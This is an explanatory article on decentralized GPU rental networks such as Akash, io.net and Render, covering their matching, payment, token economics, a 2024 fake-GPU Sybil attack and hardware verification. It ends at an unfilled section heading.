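# Decentralized GPU marketplaces and token networks for AI compute

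## What are decentralized GPU marketplaces, and which networks run them?

A decentralized GPU marketplace is an online service that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs) belonging to many separate owners. A GPU is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video games, but they also suit AI models, which mostly multiply very large tables of numbers. An owner who offers a machine is called a host, and a customer leases the machine at a set price and runs programs on it remotely. Akash, io.net, Render and Aethir are among the best-known of these networks. All four use a crypto token, a tradable unit that exists on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), to pay hosts or to reward them for joining.

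A rented GPU's usefulness depends heavily on the job. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish building AI models from using them. Pretraining starts with random weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, and adjusts them using a huge body of data. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights for a narrower task, often with a small or private dataset. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, as happens when someone asks a chatbot a question.

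These jobs have very different hardware requirements. In large-scale training, the GPUs have to exchange results at every step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Allen and colleagues estimate that training a model with 100 billion weights or more can take tens of thousands of GPUs at once, whereas 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center GPUs can serve answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Neighboring GPUs in a data center exchange data over links that carry several terabits per second, but machines owned by strangers in different cities mostly have to use the public internet. The number of GPUs on a network is therefore not enough to tell which of these jobs it can handle.

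Most people who need a GPU rent it from a large cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, or from a specialist GPU cloud such as CoreWeave or Lambda. These companies own or lease the machines and run them in data centers. Customers either pay by the hour (on-demand rental) or reserve machines for months or years ahead. In *The Supercloud for AI Is Live*, Akash's announcement that it had begun renting out GPUs, Horn complained that the clouds hold back their best hardware for reservations and give priority to their largest customers, though Akash had an obvious interest in saying so. In an ordinary cloud, the same company supplies the machine, sets the price, sends the bill and can close the account. A decentralized marketplace divides these powers among several parties, though how they are divided varies widely between networks.

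### What counts as a DePIN

The industry calls such projects DePINs, short for decentralized physical infrastructure networks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges*, credit the crypto analytics firm Messari with coining the term in 2022. It replaced several rival terms, including "MachineFi" and "Economy of Things", after an informal Twitter poll. The term spread without an agreed definition, and Messari later counted more than 650 DePIN systems without giving definitive criteria for what qualifies.

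Pooling other people's computers is an older idea than DePINs. From 1999, volunteers lent spare processing power to SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. *Are you a DePIN?* (Andrew and Ballandies, 2025) tries to distinguish DePINs from such forerunners, and from the rest of the crypto world, using a decision tree with three requirements.

A DePIN must be a three-sided platform. One group supplies the equipment, a second runs the service built on it, and a third buys that service. An electric utility has only one side in this sense, because it owns its grid and deals only with customers. (The paper wobbles over Uber, which appears first as a two-sided market and a few lines later as a three-sided platform. What matters for the test is that the suppliers are different people from those who maintain the service.)

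The suppliers must also earn blockchain tokens. Any new marketplace has a cold-start problem because customers stay away until there are machines to rent, and owners see no reason to list machines until there are customers. Tokens can attract hosts before there are customers, because hosts may accept them in the hope that their price will rise.

Finally, the thing that earns the tokens must be the contribution of physical equipment, whether that is a sensor, a storage drive or a processor. Andrew and Ballandies applied the tests to nine systems. Five of them are enough to show what each test does:

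| System | Purpose | Three-sided platform | Tokens for suppliers | Physical equipment | DePIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | Rents out computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helium | Wireless network for small devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bitcoin | Digital currency | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Climate City Cup | Residents measure air quality | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Data Lake | Patients share data with researchers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

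Bitcoin fails the test even though it has plenty of hardware and pays for it in tokens. The test requires a platform to have three sides, and Bitcoin has only two because the miners who supply the machines also provide the service.

The tree has one more branch, which separates networks by whether the location of their equipment matters. A Helium antenna serves only the area around it. If a computer on Akash disappears, one elsewhere can replace it, so the paper classes Akash as location-independent and uses it to represent similar computing networks. This is a simplification, because distance slows the traffic between GPUs that have to work together.

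The scheme has limitations. The two researchers built it from a convenience sample, starting with 140 systems suggested by the DePIN community, and Ballandies is a co-founder of WiHi, a weather-data network that passes the tests. More importantly, the tree doesn't measure decentralization. An early version required that anyone be free to join as a supplier, but the researchers dropped the requirement because they found no system in their sample that violated it. A network could therefore pass all three tests while a single company decided who joined, what they earned and which customers they served. Judging how decentralized a GPU network is requires examining who holds which powers. Allen and colleagues remark that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only".

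### Open protocols: Akash

Akash comes closest to a market that nobody owns. It is a protocol, meaning a set of published rules and open-source software, and any host that runs the software can offer machines on it. Customers post jobs, and hosts compete for them. People who hold the protocol's token, AKT, vote on decisions about it.

Overclock Labs, whose chief executive is Greg Osuri, created Akash, according to Software Engineering Daily's *A Decentralized Compute Marketplace with Greg Osuri* (2024). The first public version of the network opened in 2020, but Overclock had been spending money on the project since 2016 and paid for all development in the early years, according to Akash's *Cosmos SDK v0.53 Migration*, a funding request to token holders. The company has since sought money from Akash's community pool, a fund that token holders control. For the last quarter of 2025 and the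 first of 2026, it asked the pool for $405,345 to cover half of a labor budget of about $649,000, plus a cushion against swings in the token's price. Token holders can refuse such requests, but Overclock still does much of the engineering.

Akash began by renting out ordinary computing power and added Nvidia GPUs in 2023. Horn reported that during the public trial before that launch, hosts offered both data-center GPUs (the H100 and the older A100) and gaming cards from Nvidia's 30 and 40 series. Gaming cards have too little memory for the largest AI models but can run inference on smaller ones. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, who logged in to review the service for a ranking of GPU clouds, noticed mostly the cheaper cards. Their review, *Akash Network*, describes many different consumer-grade GPUs.

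Akash has run since its launch on its own blockchain, built with a toolkit called Cosmos, but it is now leaving that blockchain. In October 2025 The Block reported that Osuri wanted a new home for the network and considered Solana, a large blockchain that thousands of applications share, a "strong contender". Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reports that token holders approved the move in a vote that closed on November 2, 2026, with 97.3% in favor and a turnout of 69.4%. Cost is a large part of the case for moving. Akash pays around 100 validators, the operators who keep its blockchain running, and it projects that fees for the whole marketplace on Solana would be 0.075 SOL a day, or about $7 at the price of Solana's token that week.

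As Daodu explains, the vote approved a Solana version of the AKT token and a one-way bridge, open for two years, through which holders can exchange old tokens for new. That same day, Akash (2026) announced the outcome as "its move to Solana". But moving the marketplace, where customers find and lease machines, needs a second vote, which has no date. First Akash plans a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more hosts, then a 14-day rehearsal.

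Two other changes at Akash in 2026 affect who controls access. Akash split its customer website in two. Console takes credit cards and manages the customer's crypto wallet, so billing works much as it does on an ordinary cloud. Console Air lets customers hold their own keys and even run the site's software themselves. On November 17, Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced a plan for contracts that secure GPU capacity for a future date. Akash once criticized the big clouds for selling their capacity in advance, but it now intends to offer something similar, with capacity from many hosts.

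### Company-run networks with a token: io.net and Aethir

A company runs io.net and handles much of what Akash leaves to the protocol. Its software runs on every host's machine, checks the hardware, monitors its availability and combines GPUs from different hosts into clusters that a customer can rent as a unit. The hosts, who own the hardware, are a mix of independent data centers, former cryptocurrency miners and people with gaming PCs.

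io.net grew out of a team that built quantitative trading systems until 2022, then built a product around a problem it had faced itself, finding enough cheap computing power. Venture capital firms invested $30 million in March 2024. Solana Compass' *io.net* records that the token launched on Solana in June of that year. The same profile says that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can now start and stop machines on io.net without a person at the keyboard. An agent whose account runs low can top it up with as little as $1 in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

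Aethir has a similar model but rents out GPUs mainly from data centers and other commercial owners. Customers use them for AI and for cloud gaming, in which a remote machine renders the game and streams it to the player. Aethir's token also dates from June 2024. It runs on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for applications, and on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.

### A network that began with graphics: Render

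Render started with one kind of job, turning artists' 3D models into finished frames for films and animations. Each frame can be rendered independently on a separate machine, so the work suits scattered GPUs far better than training AI models does. OTOY, a Los Angeles company that makes rendering software, sold the first tokens in 2017 and opened the network in 2020. The network's natural customers were artists and studios, and the sort of GPUs they use were a natural source of supply. A separate foundation now looks after the network, and token holders vote on changes.

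Render moved from Ethereum to Solana in 2023, and Daodu treats it as a precedent for the move Akash is beginning. Render has also expanded beyond graphics. Other services, including io.net, began using its GPUs for AI work, and Render later added its own section for general computing. It now competes with the other networks for some of the same customers, using a supply of hardware that was built up for graphics work.

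### Marketplaces without a token: Vast.ai and Salad

Vast.ai and Salad, both from the late 2010s, rent out strangers' GPUs without issuing a token. Vast.ai lists machines from hobbyists and professional operators side by side. One of its hosts is a Bitcoin miner whose GPU in Oklahoma reached the marketplace's top reliability tier, according to Disrupts' *PowerCompute GPU earns Verified status as micro-scaler HPC bet grows*. Salad uses home gaming PCs and gives their owners credit to spend on things like games and gift cards.

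Vast.ai and Salad both fail the second test in the decision tree, so neither is a DePIN. Customers may not notice the difference, because someone else's computer runs the job either way. If the two companies can find enough hosts by paying them in the ordinary way, this business doesn't need a token, though one may speed up the early years. Some of the risks also don't come from crypto. A company that rents out other people's machines has to decide how closely to check its customers, whether it pays its hosts in tokens or in dollars.

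### The case for these networks, and the worry

Supporters make two main claims. The first is that using idle GPUs should be cheaper and quicker than building another data center. Gaming PCs sit unused for most of the day, and many miners were left with spare GPUs when Ethereum ended mining in 2022. The argument is sound, but token rewards complicate it. If a network rewards owners before it has customers, it can attract people who buy or connect machines mainly to collect tokens, and those machines may be as idle on the network as they would have been off it.

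The second claim is that nobody needs permission. Horn presented Akash as a way to use GPUs "permissionlessly", and as a check on the concentration of computing power in a few large corporations. This appeals to students and start-ups that a big cloud provider would serve last. Crypto already works this way. As Allen and colleagues note, people can open accounts and move money without registering or identifying themselves.

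The worry is that a network that admits a student without asking questions may also admit a sanctioned user, meaning a person, company or government that the law forbids others to deal with. It may also admit an export-restricted user, such as a company headquartered in China that needs a US license for access to advanced chips. Most export-restricted users are not sanctioned, and the two raise different legal problems. In both cases, an ordinary cloud company can at least see the account, the payment and the size of the order, and can refuse service.

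How much of that safeguard is lost depends on the type of network. Io.net, Aethir, Vast.ai and Salad each have a company in the middle that could check customers if it chose to or if a government required it. Akash's Console has one too, because somebody has to process credit card payments. But a customer who runs Console Air with a private wallet can lease a machine without such a company, leaving only the host to ask who is renting it and why.

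## How is a GPU matched to a customer and paid for?

Akash uses a reverse auction. A customer describes a job and names the highest price they will pay, and hosts then bid against each other to charge less. io.net and Render assign work without an auction.

### An Akash job, step by step

Suppose a small company wants to run an AI model on a rented GPU. It first writes a deployment file, a short text file listing the programs to run, the hardware they need and the most the company will pay. The programs come in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, so they behave the same way on any host's machine. The company can also use the file to limit which hosts are eligible, for example to those in one region or those whose hardware an outside auditor has checked.

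The company then posts the job to Akash's blockchain with a deposit. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the minimum deposit is about 5 ACT. An ACT is a credit for one dollar's worth of computing, and customers get it by converting AKT, Akash's token, or paying with a card.

Posting the job opens an order, which hosts can bid on for about five minutes, though most bids arrive within two. Each bidder also puts down a deposit to deter insincere bids, and gets it back when the bid closes. Bidders set the hardware aside until the customer decides.

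In the guide's example, three hosts ask for 8,500, 9,000 and 9,200 millionths of an ACT per block. A block is a batch of new entries on the blockchain, and Akash adds one about every six seconds, or 600 an hour, so the lowest bid comes to $5.10 an hour. The customer may choose a higher bid to get a particular location or a feature such as permanent storage, both of which appear in a sample bid in Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. Accepting a bid creates the lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine. The other hosts can then offer their hardware to someone else.

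The host doesn't learn what program it will run until the lease exists and the customer sends it a manifest directly over the internet. The manifest is a fuller version of the deployment file that names the containers and their settings. The host's software checks the manifest against the lease, downloads the containers and starts them, usually within a minute. If no manifest arrives within five minutes, the software closes the lease by default, according to Akash Network's *Manifest Service*. Otherwise a customer could tie up a machine by leasing it and disappearing.

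This order of events limits how far hosts can screen customers. A host that objects to a certain program can't refuse to bid on it, because the host learns the program's name only after the customer has accepted its bid. The host can then read the manifest and end the lease. Akash has published instructions for a script that does this automatically by searching for containers the host doesn't want. But the script identifies containers by name, and a customer can rename them. Customers can also swap in a different container during the lease without asking for new bids, although changing the number of GPUs means starting again. A customer can also divide an application among several hosts, each with its own lease, so that no single host sees all of it.

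### Paying by the block

The blockchain's software holds the customer's deposit in an escrow account that neither side can empty at will. With every block, which comes every six seconds, the amount owed to the host rises by the agreed price. Making a separate transfer for every lease at each block would put a heavy load on the blockchain, so the software keeps a running total and the host collects its earnings from time to time.

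At $5.10 an hour, the minimum deposit would last about 59 minutes. (One sample calculation in the guide misplaces a decimal point and gives the cost of running the same lease for more than eight hours as 4.25 ACT instead of 42.5.) The customer can add money at any time, but if the account runs out, the containers stop immediately. A lease also ends when the customer or, more rarely, the host closes it, and the customer gets back whatever is left in escrow. Since March 2026 the blockchain has been able to record why a lease ended, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a summary of research by Messari.

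Customers who pay through Akash's Console website see little of this. Akash Network's *how funding works* describes an account in dollars, which customers can fill with a card or a coupon code. New users get some trial credit without a card. Console converts the dollars to ACT, keeps about two days' worth of each job's cost in escrow and tops it up automatically. In late 2025 Akash began letting several people fund the same job. Javed's *Q4 2025 Report*, on Akash's blog, gives the example of grant programs that pay for computing without controlling the work.

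Anyone can inspect some of these steps on Akash's blockchain, while others leave almost no public trace:

| Step | Information involved | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Card details, dollars paid | Customer, Console and card company |
| Order | Hardware needed, placement rules, price ceiling | Public |
| Bids and lease | Host's address, price, start of lease | Public |
| Manifest | Names of containers, settings | Customer and host; the public sees only a hash |
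| Running the job | Data, questions to the model, results | Customer, and possibly the host |
| Settlement and closing | Amounts paid and returned, end of lease | Public |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* describes the manifest itself as a public document on the blockchain, which conflicts with the two technical guides. The guides are more convincing because they explain how the manifest reaches the host. In the overview, "manifest" is probably a loose term for the hardware and price terms, which are public.

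An outsider can therefore see that an account leased a particular kind of GPU for nine hours at a particular price, but not whether the GPU was answering customer-service questions or training a model to write malware. Connecting the account to a real person is a separate problem.

### How io.net and Render assign work

io.net's customers don't post a job and wait for offers. They choose what the cluster is for, where it should be, how fast its internet connections should be and which security certifications the hosts should have. The company's software then picks the machines and joins them over an encrypted private network. To spread a program across the machines it uses Ray, a widely used open-source tool for this kind of work. io.net has advertised clusters in under 90 seconds, with a minimum rental of one hour.

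The company's system also sets prices, so customers don't have to compare hosts. Prices change with supply and demand, and a data-center GPU with a fast connection and a security certificate costs more than a gaming card without one.

Render splits an artist's animation into frames and sends them to different hosts. A ten-second shot at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, so in principle 240 machines could each render one at the same time. If one fails, another can redo its frame without affecting the rest. Render charges according to how much work a GPU can do on a standard speed test, so an hour on a fast card costs more than an hour on a slow one. Customers can also pay extra to have their work rendered first.

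A host on the graphics side of Render's network receives only scenes to draw, which leaves much less room for misuse than on Akash, where a host receives whatever program the customer chooses. Render's newer section for general computing doesn't have this limit.

### Why not just charge dollars?

Paying in a network's own token exposes customers and hosts to changes in the token's price. TokenPost reports that AKT cost about $0.28 on February 5, 2026 and around $0.60 on March 21. A customer who had agreed in early February to pay a fixed number of AKT per hour would have been paying more than twice as much in dollars by late March. A fall in the token's price hurts the host, because its electricity bill stays the same. Daodu records a 12.1% fall in AKT in one week that autumn.

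Akash at first accepted payment only in AKT. It later accepted digital dollars such as USDC as well, and gave a share of the fees to people who "stake" AKT, or lock up tokens to help secure the blockchain. Business grew, according to Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the specification for the current payment system. But customers no longer needed AKT, and the stakers' share of fees was too small to make up for the lost demand. Javed (2026), in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*, argues that every DePIN eventually faces this problem, because its token loses its purpose if it charges dollars and businesses go elsewhere if it insists on tokens.

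Dollar payments served customers and hosts well, but AKT holders lost out. Akash Network's *Buy Back and Burn AKT*, a draft proposal, makes the broader argument that weak demand for AKT could make the blockchain less secure. Validators put up AKT as collateral, so a lower token price makes it cheaper to buy enough to attack the network. This is a fair concern for a blockchain that secures itself, but it will lose most of its force if the marketplace moves to Solana, which has its own validators and token.

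### How Akash's burn-and-mint system works

Akash lets customers budget in dollars but routes every payment through AKT. The system went live on March 23, 2026, according to Javed's *Q1 2026 Report*. A customer who wants $100 of computing either supplies $100 worth of AKT or pays by card, and Console uses the card payment to buy AKT on the open market. The network takes the AKT out of circulation, which Akash calls burning, and issues 100 ACT in its place. Nobody can trade ACT or transfer it to someone else. Customers can spend it on computing on Akash and convert any unused ACT back into AKT.

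The host earns ACT as the job runs. In the original specification, the network paid hosts directly in AKT, but Akash Network's *Provider Settlement*, a plan for testing the system, has the host receive ACT and then convert it to AKT at the price at the time of conversion.

Suppose the customer pays $100 when AKT costs $0.50, so the network burns 200 AKT. The number it later issues to the host depends on the price at the time of conversion (leaving aside a small charge of up to 0.25%):

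| AKT price when the host converts | AKT the host receives | Net change in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 166.67 | 33.33 fewer |
| $0.50 | 200 | None |
| $0.40 | 250 | 50 more |

The host gets $100 worth of AKT in all three cases. In general, a payment of D dollars changes the supply by D/P₂ − D/P₁ tokens, where P₁ is the price when the customer pays and P₂ the price when the host converts. (Akash's specification subtracts the other way round, so its figure for the change in supply is positive when supply falls.)

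As the table shows, a job on Akash is deflationary, meaning it leaves fewer tokens in circulation, only if the price of AKT rises between the two payments. This contradicts some of the advertising, such as Javed's claim that the system turns every job into "a deflationary event". The specification includes an example in which the price falls and the supply grows.

It then suggests that the gains and losses balance over time, but a 10-cent fall adds 50 tokens while a 10-cent rise removes only 33. If both were equally likely, the average job would add about eight tokens to the supply. The imbalance comes from dividing by the price, and it would persist for any price that moved up and down without a trend. It is small when only a few days pass between the customer paying and the host being paid, as is usual if customers keep their balances low.

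The 200 "burned" AKT go into a vault, an account that only the network can spend from, and the network pays hosts from it before creating new tokens. If AKT rises to $0.60, the 33 tokens left over stay in the vault and can go to other hosts later, when the price has fallen. Javed's description of them as permanently removed is therefore too strong, since they are out of circulation only until the network pays them out.

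How much the system raises demand for AKT depends partly on whether hosts keep or sell it. Every $100 job causes someone to buy $100 worth of AKT. But hosts pay for electricity and hardware in ordinary money, and a host that wants dollars must convert its ACT to AKT and sell it. If all hosts did so immediately, the purchases and sales would roughly cancel out, except for the AKT held in the vault while jobs are running. Any AKT that hosts chose to keep would add to net demand.

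Little AKT has been burned so far. TokenPost reports that 53,520 AKT had been burned by March 31, about a week after the launch. That was 0.02% of the AKT in circulation, worth about $27,000 at that day's price. It isn't clear whether the total is net of AKT issued to hosts over the same days.

### What happens when the price falls quickly

The vault has to cover what the network owes. Akash tracks this with a collateral ratio, which is the value of the AKT in the vault divided by the value of all outstanding ACT. In the example, 200 AKT at $0.50 back 100 ACT, a ratio of exactly 1. At $0.475 the ratio is 0.95, and the system issues a warning. At $0.45 the ratio is 0.90, and below that the network stops creating ACT until the ratio recovers.

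With nothing else in the vault, a 10% fall in AKT's price would bring the system to that point, and AKT can fall that far in a week. Akash therefore added 300,000 AKT from the community pool at the start, as set out in Polkachu's *Prop 318*, the text of the upgrade that token holders approved. That was worth about $150,000 at the end of March, more than half of what customers spent on leases that quarter, so it should absorb sizeable losses. Part of it was needed from the first day, because the upgrade also converted existing customers' digital dollars into ACT at one to one, and nobody had bought AKT to back that ACT.

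During a halt, people can still convert ACT back into AKT, according to Akash Network's *Circuit Breaker Halt State Testing*. Customers with running jobs can top up their escrow accounts in AKT. This keeps the machines on, but it means customers are again paying in a volatile token when its price is falling fastest.

The specification cites algorithmic stablecoins, digital dollars that rely on a second token to hold their value, as an influence. The best-known, TerraUSD, collapsed in May 2022. Its holders rushed to swap it for a sister token, Luna, and the system created so much Luna to pay them that its price fell to almost nothing. Akash's system has the same basic link, since it must issue more AKT whenever AKT's price drops. But people bought billions of TerraUSD to hold and trade, whereas ACT exists only to pay for computing and nobody can speculate in it. The amount of ACT outstanding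 is also very small next to the total value of AKT, which was about $131 million in March, so Akash would have to become far busier before a similar collapse could happen.

A false price could do damage sooner, because anyone who made AKT look more expensive than it was could get too much ACT for it, and anyone who made it look cheaper could get too much AKT back. The network averages prices over time to make brief manipulation less profitable. The specification called for comparing two independent price feeds, but the launch proposal authorized only one, from the data service Pyth. Pyth's prices reach Akash through a system that needs signatures from 13 of 19 outside operators.

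Akash tried the whole arrangement on a test network for two weeks beforehand, offering $10,000 in rewards to about 250 participants. They found one bug, according to Javed. When the ratio fell into the warning range, the system skipped the warning and stopped issuing ACT altogether. Akash fixed it, and later tests ran without problems. The two weeks of testing provide some evidence about the code, but not about how people will behave when they have real money in the vault and the price is dropping.

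### Render burns tokens too, but mints them differently

Render also prices its work in dollars and burns the tokens that customers spend. But while Akash issues AKT to cover a particular debt to a particular host, Render issues new tokens on a schedule that declines over the years and divides part of them among its hosts. The number of new tokens doesn't depend on how much customers have just paid.

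For example, if the schedule releases 500,000 tokens a month and customers spend $1 million a month, burning will match minting only when a token costs $2. At $4, the customers' $1 million burns 250,000 tokens, and the supply grows by 250,000. In theory, the extra tokens push the price down toward $2. At $1, the network would burn a million tokens and the supply would shrink, which should push the price up. This balance between burning and minting is the "equilibrium" in "burn-and-mint equilibrium", the full name of these systems. The theory ties the token's price to what customers spend, but in practice traders can hold the price well away from that level for years if they expect the number of customers to rise or fall.

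A shrinking token supply doesn't guarantee a rising price either. The Akash specification cites Helium, the wireless network, as proof that the idea works, because growing use eventually made Helium burn more tokens than it created. But by Daodu's figures, Helium's token has lost 81% of its value since the network moved to Solana, and Render's has lost 89%.

The new AKT that an Akash host receives when it converts its ACT is therefore a customer's payment in another form. But the new tokens that Render issues on its schedule can be worth much more than customers paid. When they are, holders of existing tokens cover the difference, because each of their tokens becomes a smaller share of the total.

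### Paying hosts to wait

Many networks also reward hosts just for being available. io.net's original scheme released new tokens every hour to hosts who had locked up some tokens as a deposit and whose machines passed its checks, whether or not anyone was renting those machines. Hosts on such networks can earn both customer payments and availability rewards, but only the customer payments are evidence of demand for their GPUs.

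Availability rewards can encourage hosts to connect cheap GPUs whether or not customers rent them. If an old gaming card costs $5 a month to keep switched on and connected, and the network pays $20 a month in tokens for being available, the host profits even if no customer ever rents the card. Connecting ten such cards would earn more, and the cheapest cards that qualify bring the best return. Pretending to own GPUs costs even less, and attackers tried that on io.net in 2024.

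*EconAgentic in DePIN Markets* (Liu and Schweitzer, 2025) models a typical network that sets aside 600 million of its one billion tokens for hosts and releases half of those in equal monthly amounts over the first four years, or 6.25 million tokens a month. If 50 machines share them equally, each earns 125,000 a month, and if 500 machines join, each earns 12,500. At two cents a token, the owner of one of those 500 machines would make $250 a month even with no customers. Owners will keep joining until the reward barely covers their costs, so the size of the reward determines how much hardware joins the network.

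Hosts who need money for their bills sell their tokens, which tends to push the token's price down. A lower price makes the token rewards worth less, so hosts with no customers have little reason to stay. A network can lose much of its capacity this way even if it keeps all its business.

There is still a good case for some subsidy, because a new marketplace has to get past the cold-start problem. Ordinary companies do that with investors' money, as Uber did when it spent heavily on bonuses for drivers in new cities. A token lets a project without much cash do something similar. Being on call also has some value. Many electricity markets pay power stations to be available on a cold evening, even though some of them hardly run all year.

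Liu and Schweitzer make a stronger claim, based on a rule of thumb known as Metcalfe's law, that a network's value grows with the square of the number of machines connected to it. The law suits telephones better than GPUs. Each new telephone gives every existing owner one more person to call, but a customer who needs one GPU gains little from the ten-thousandth, particularly if thousands are already idle. More machines do help with choice, price and reliability, but past a certain point, subsidizing machines that customers don't want increases the size of the network without increasing its value.

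It matters, then, whether customer revenue replaces the rewards as the network grows. io.net has designed a newer scheme, the Incentive Dynamic Engine, to address this. Instead of releasing tokens on a fixed timetable, the scheme is meant to adjust rewards to demand and give hosts a steadier dollar income by building up reserves when business is good and drawing on them when it is slow. That should attract fewer people who only want the tokens. But the scheme still subsidizes hosts, and the reserves will run down if business stays slow.

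Akash keeps a separate fund for encouraging hosts, and any unspent money must go back to the community pool. Over 2025 the fund returned 3.37 million AKT (about $1.2 million at the price on New Year's Day), including 1.6 million AKT in the last quarter. Javed presents this as a sign of financial discipline, but the fund would also have money left over if the program had trouble finding enough hosts worth paying.

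## Can a stranger's GPU be trusted?

Someone who rents a GPU from a stranger takes three risks. The GPU may not exist, or may be a cheaper model than the listing claims. A real GPU may return wrong answers because its owner cuts corners to save money. And an owner who does the work correctly may still copy the customer's data. Safeguards against one risk often don't protect against the others. A speed test, for example, can expose a fake card but can't reveal whether the owner is reading the memory.

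### The fake GPUs on io.net

io.net had no token yet in April 2024. Hosts expected an airdrop, a free distribution of the coming token, and some of them tried to enlarge their share by connecting GPUs that didn't exist. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, Ahmad Shadid, the chief executive at the time, described a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect. That figure counts attempts, not fakes that got through. Shadid called it a Sybil attack, the usual name for one participant pretending to be many.

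Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two of the ways people faked GPUs on io.net. Some sold "virtualized" GPUs, which were software presented as hardware. Others exploited a leak of user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on the public page showing io.net's network.

Outsiders had already noticed inconsistencies in io.net's numbers. The most vocal was Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive. An io.net executive hinted that Shkreli was planning a rival product, but io.net's own figures soon supported his complaint. The network had recently appeared to have more than half a million machines. After running tests, io.net cut the number to 120,000 "verified" machines, then found that attackers had manipulated that count too. It settled on about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and suitable for combining into clusters.

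Nine out of ten machines that had passed the company's first round of tests dropped out in the next. Some may have been real GPUs that were switched off or couldn't join a cluster, since the last count used a stricter definition. All these numbers come from io.net, and Protos noted that others had found them hard to verify.

io.net spent several days blocking fake devices. The cleanup also disrupted honest hosts, and Shadid warned that supply might stay low until they had rejoined. The company then announced a second rewards program for hosts, running from May 1 to May 30. It still wanted to pay people for bringing hardware, so the reason to cheat remained, and everything depended on better checks.

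### How a network can check hardware

A network can't rely on a machine's own report of its hardware, because the host controls the software that produces the report. Akash's *AEP-86*, which specifies a new system for checking hosts, lists the ways a host can lie, starting with the easiest. A host can intercept the checking program's queries before they reach the operating system, replace the files that describe the hardware, alter the operating system itself, or run the checking program inside a virtual machine with a fake processor. It can also own eight real GPUs and advertise all eight while other customers are using four of them.

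Akash's main defense is a benchmark in which an auditor deploys a real job and measures how fast it runs. A host that claims eight A100s has to match their speed. Akash believes nobody can fake this without the hardware, which is roughly right for a single test. But a host could rent a real A100 for an hour to pass, or use one card to pass the test for ten listings in turn. To catch this, auditors have to repeat the tests without warning and sometimes test many machines at once. The specification calls for periodic benchmarks at its higher levels of trust, including some while the host is serving paying customers.

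Hosts are rated at one of five levels. Those at the lowest have only registered. To move up, they must identify themselves and run signed software, then pass tests of their hardware and location, then keep their machines available more than 99% of the time for 90 days. The highest level requires an outside auditor to visit the data center. From the middle level upward, hosts must also post a deposit in AKT that grows with the capacity they declare, and they lose it if someone proves that they misrepresented their hardware. They regularly publish a hash of their inventory on the blockchain, and a host that stops doing so loses its rating until it resumes.

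Token holders approve the auditors, who post deposits too. If two auditors rate the same host more than one level apart, the system cancels both ratings and freezes their deposits.

This is more a plan than a working system. Overclock Labs asked token holders to fund development of the checks in the second quarter of 2026, in a proposal published by Polkachu. Akash (2026) released the software on June 4 as an alpha, an early version for testing. The system it is meant to replace has only two ratings, audited and not audited, and depends on people to do the auditing.

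### Why paying for declared capacity invites fakes

A network that rewards hosts for being available needs an accurate measure of how much hardware they have, but hosts have a reason to exaggerate. Two researchers at Ritual, a company building a blockchain for AI, call a system that gets honest reports from hosts a capacity oracle. Their paper, *Capacity oracles* (maryam and mike, 2026), begins with a random audit. Each host declares its capacity, and the network occasionally requests all of it at once. A host that delivers gets its costs back plus a reward that grows with the capacity declared, while one that falls short gets nothing.

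If every host has only one account, hosts earn the most by being honest, because claiming too little shrinks the reward and claiming too much forfeits it. But suppose the network audits each account with a probability of 1%, and the owner of one GPU registers it under 100 names. The chance that the network audits at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If it audits two at once, one will fail, but the owner loses nothing. The owner therefore collects the reward far more often, and the network counts the one GPU as 100.

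Requiring a deposit that hosts lose if they fail an audit works against small hosts. If the network audits 10% of accounts and someone registers one GPU twice, their chance of collecting a reward rises from 10% to 19%, but there is a 1% chance that the network will audit both accounts and take a deposit. Registering twice becomes unprofitable once the deposit is more than nine times the reward.

Large hosts can avoid the penalty. A company with 1,000 GPUs could register 5,000, each under a separate account. The network will ask for about 500 of them, give or take a few dozen, which the company can easily supply. It would fail only if the network picked more than 1,000, which will practically never happen. If rewards are proportional to capacity, the company earns five times what it would by being honest. Maryam and Mike show that this strategy can beat a deposit of any finite size, assuming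 the attacker can afford one for every account. In practice, tying up that much money would discourage some attackers, even though they would expect to get it back.

Their preferred solution is to make rewards rise faster than capacity, so that one large account earns more than two accounts half its size. They calculate that if rewards rise only slightly faster, and the deposit is about ten times the cost of the work, a network could get an accurate count for about 20% of the cost of running all the hardware at full capacity. Using real customers' jobs as audits can lower that cost. The drawback is that these rules favor large, wealthy hosts on networks that advertise themselves as open to everyone.

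io.net was in a worse position than the network in this model. Hosts couldn't have put up the token as a deposit in April 2024, because it didn't exist. A market that pays hosts only when customers rent their machines gives them much less reason to invent GPUs, though they may still pass off a cheap card as an expensive one.

The model also assumes that the network can check for free whether a host has done its work correctly, which is itself a hard problem.

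### Asking three hosts and taking a vote

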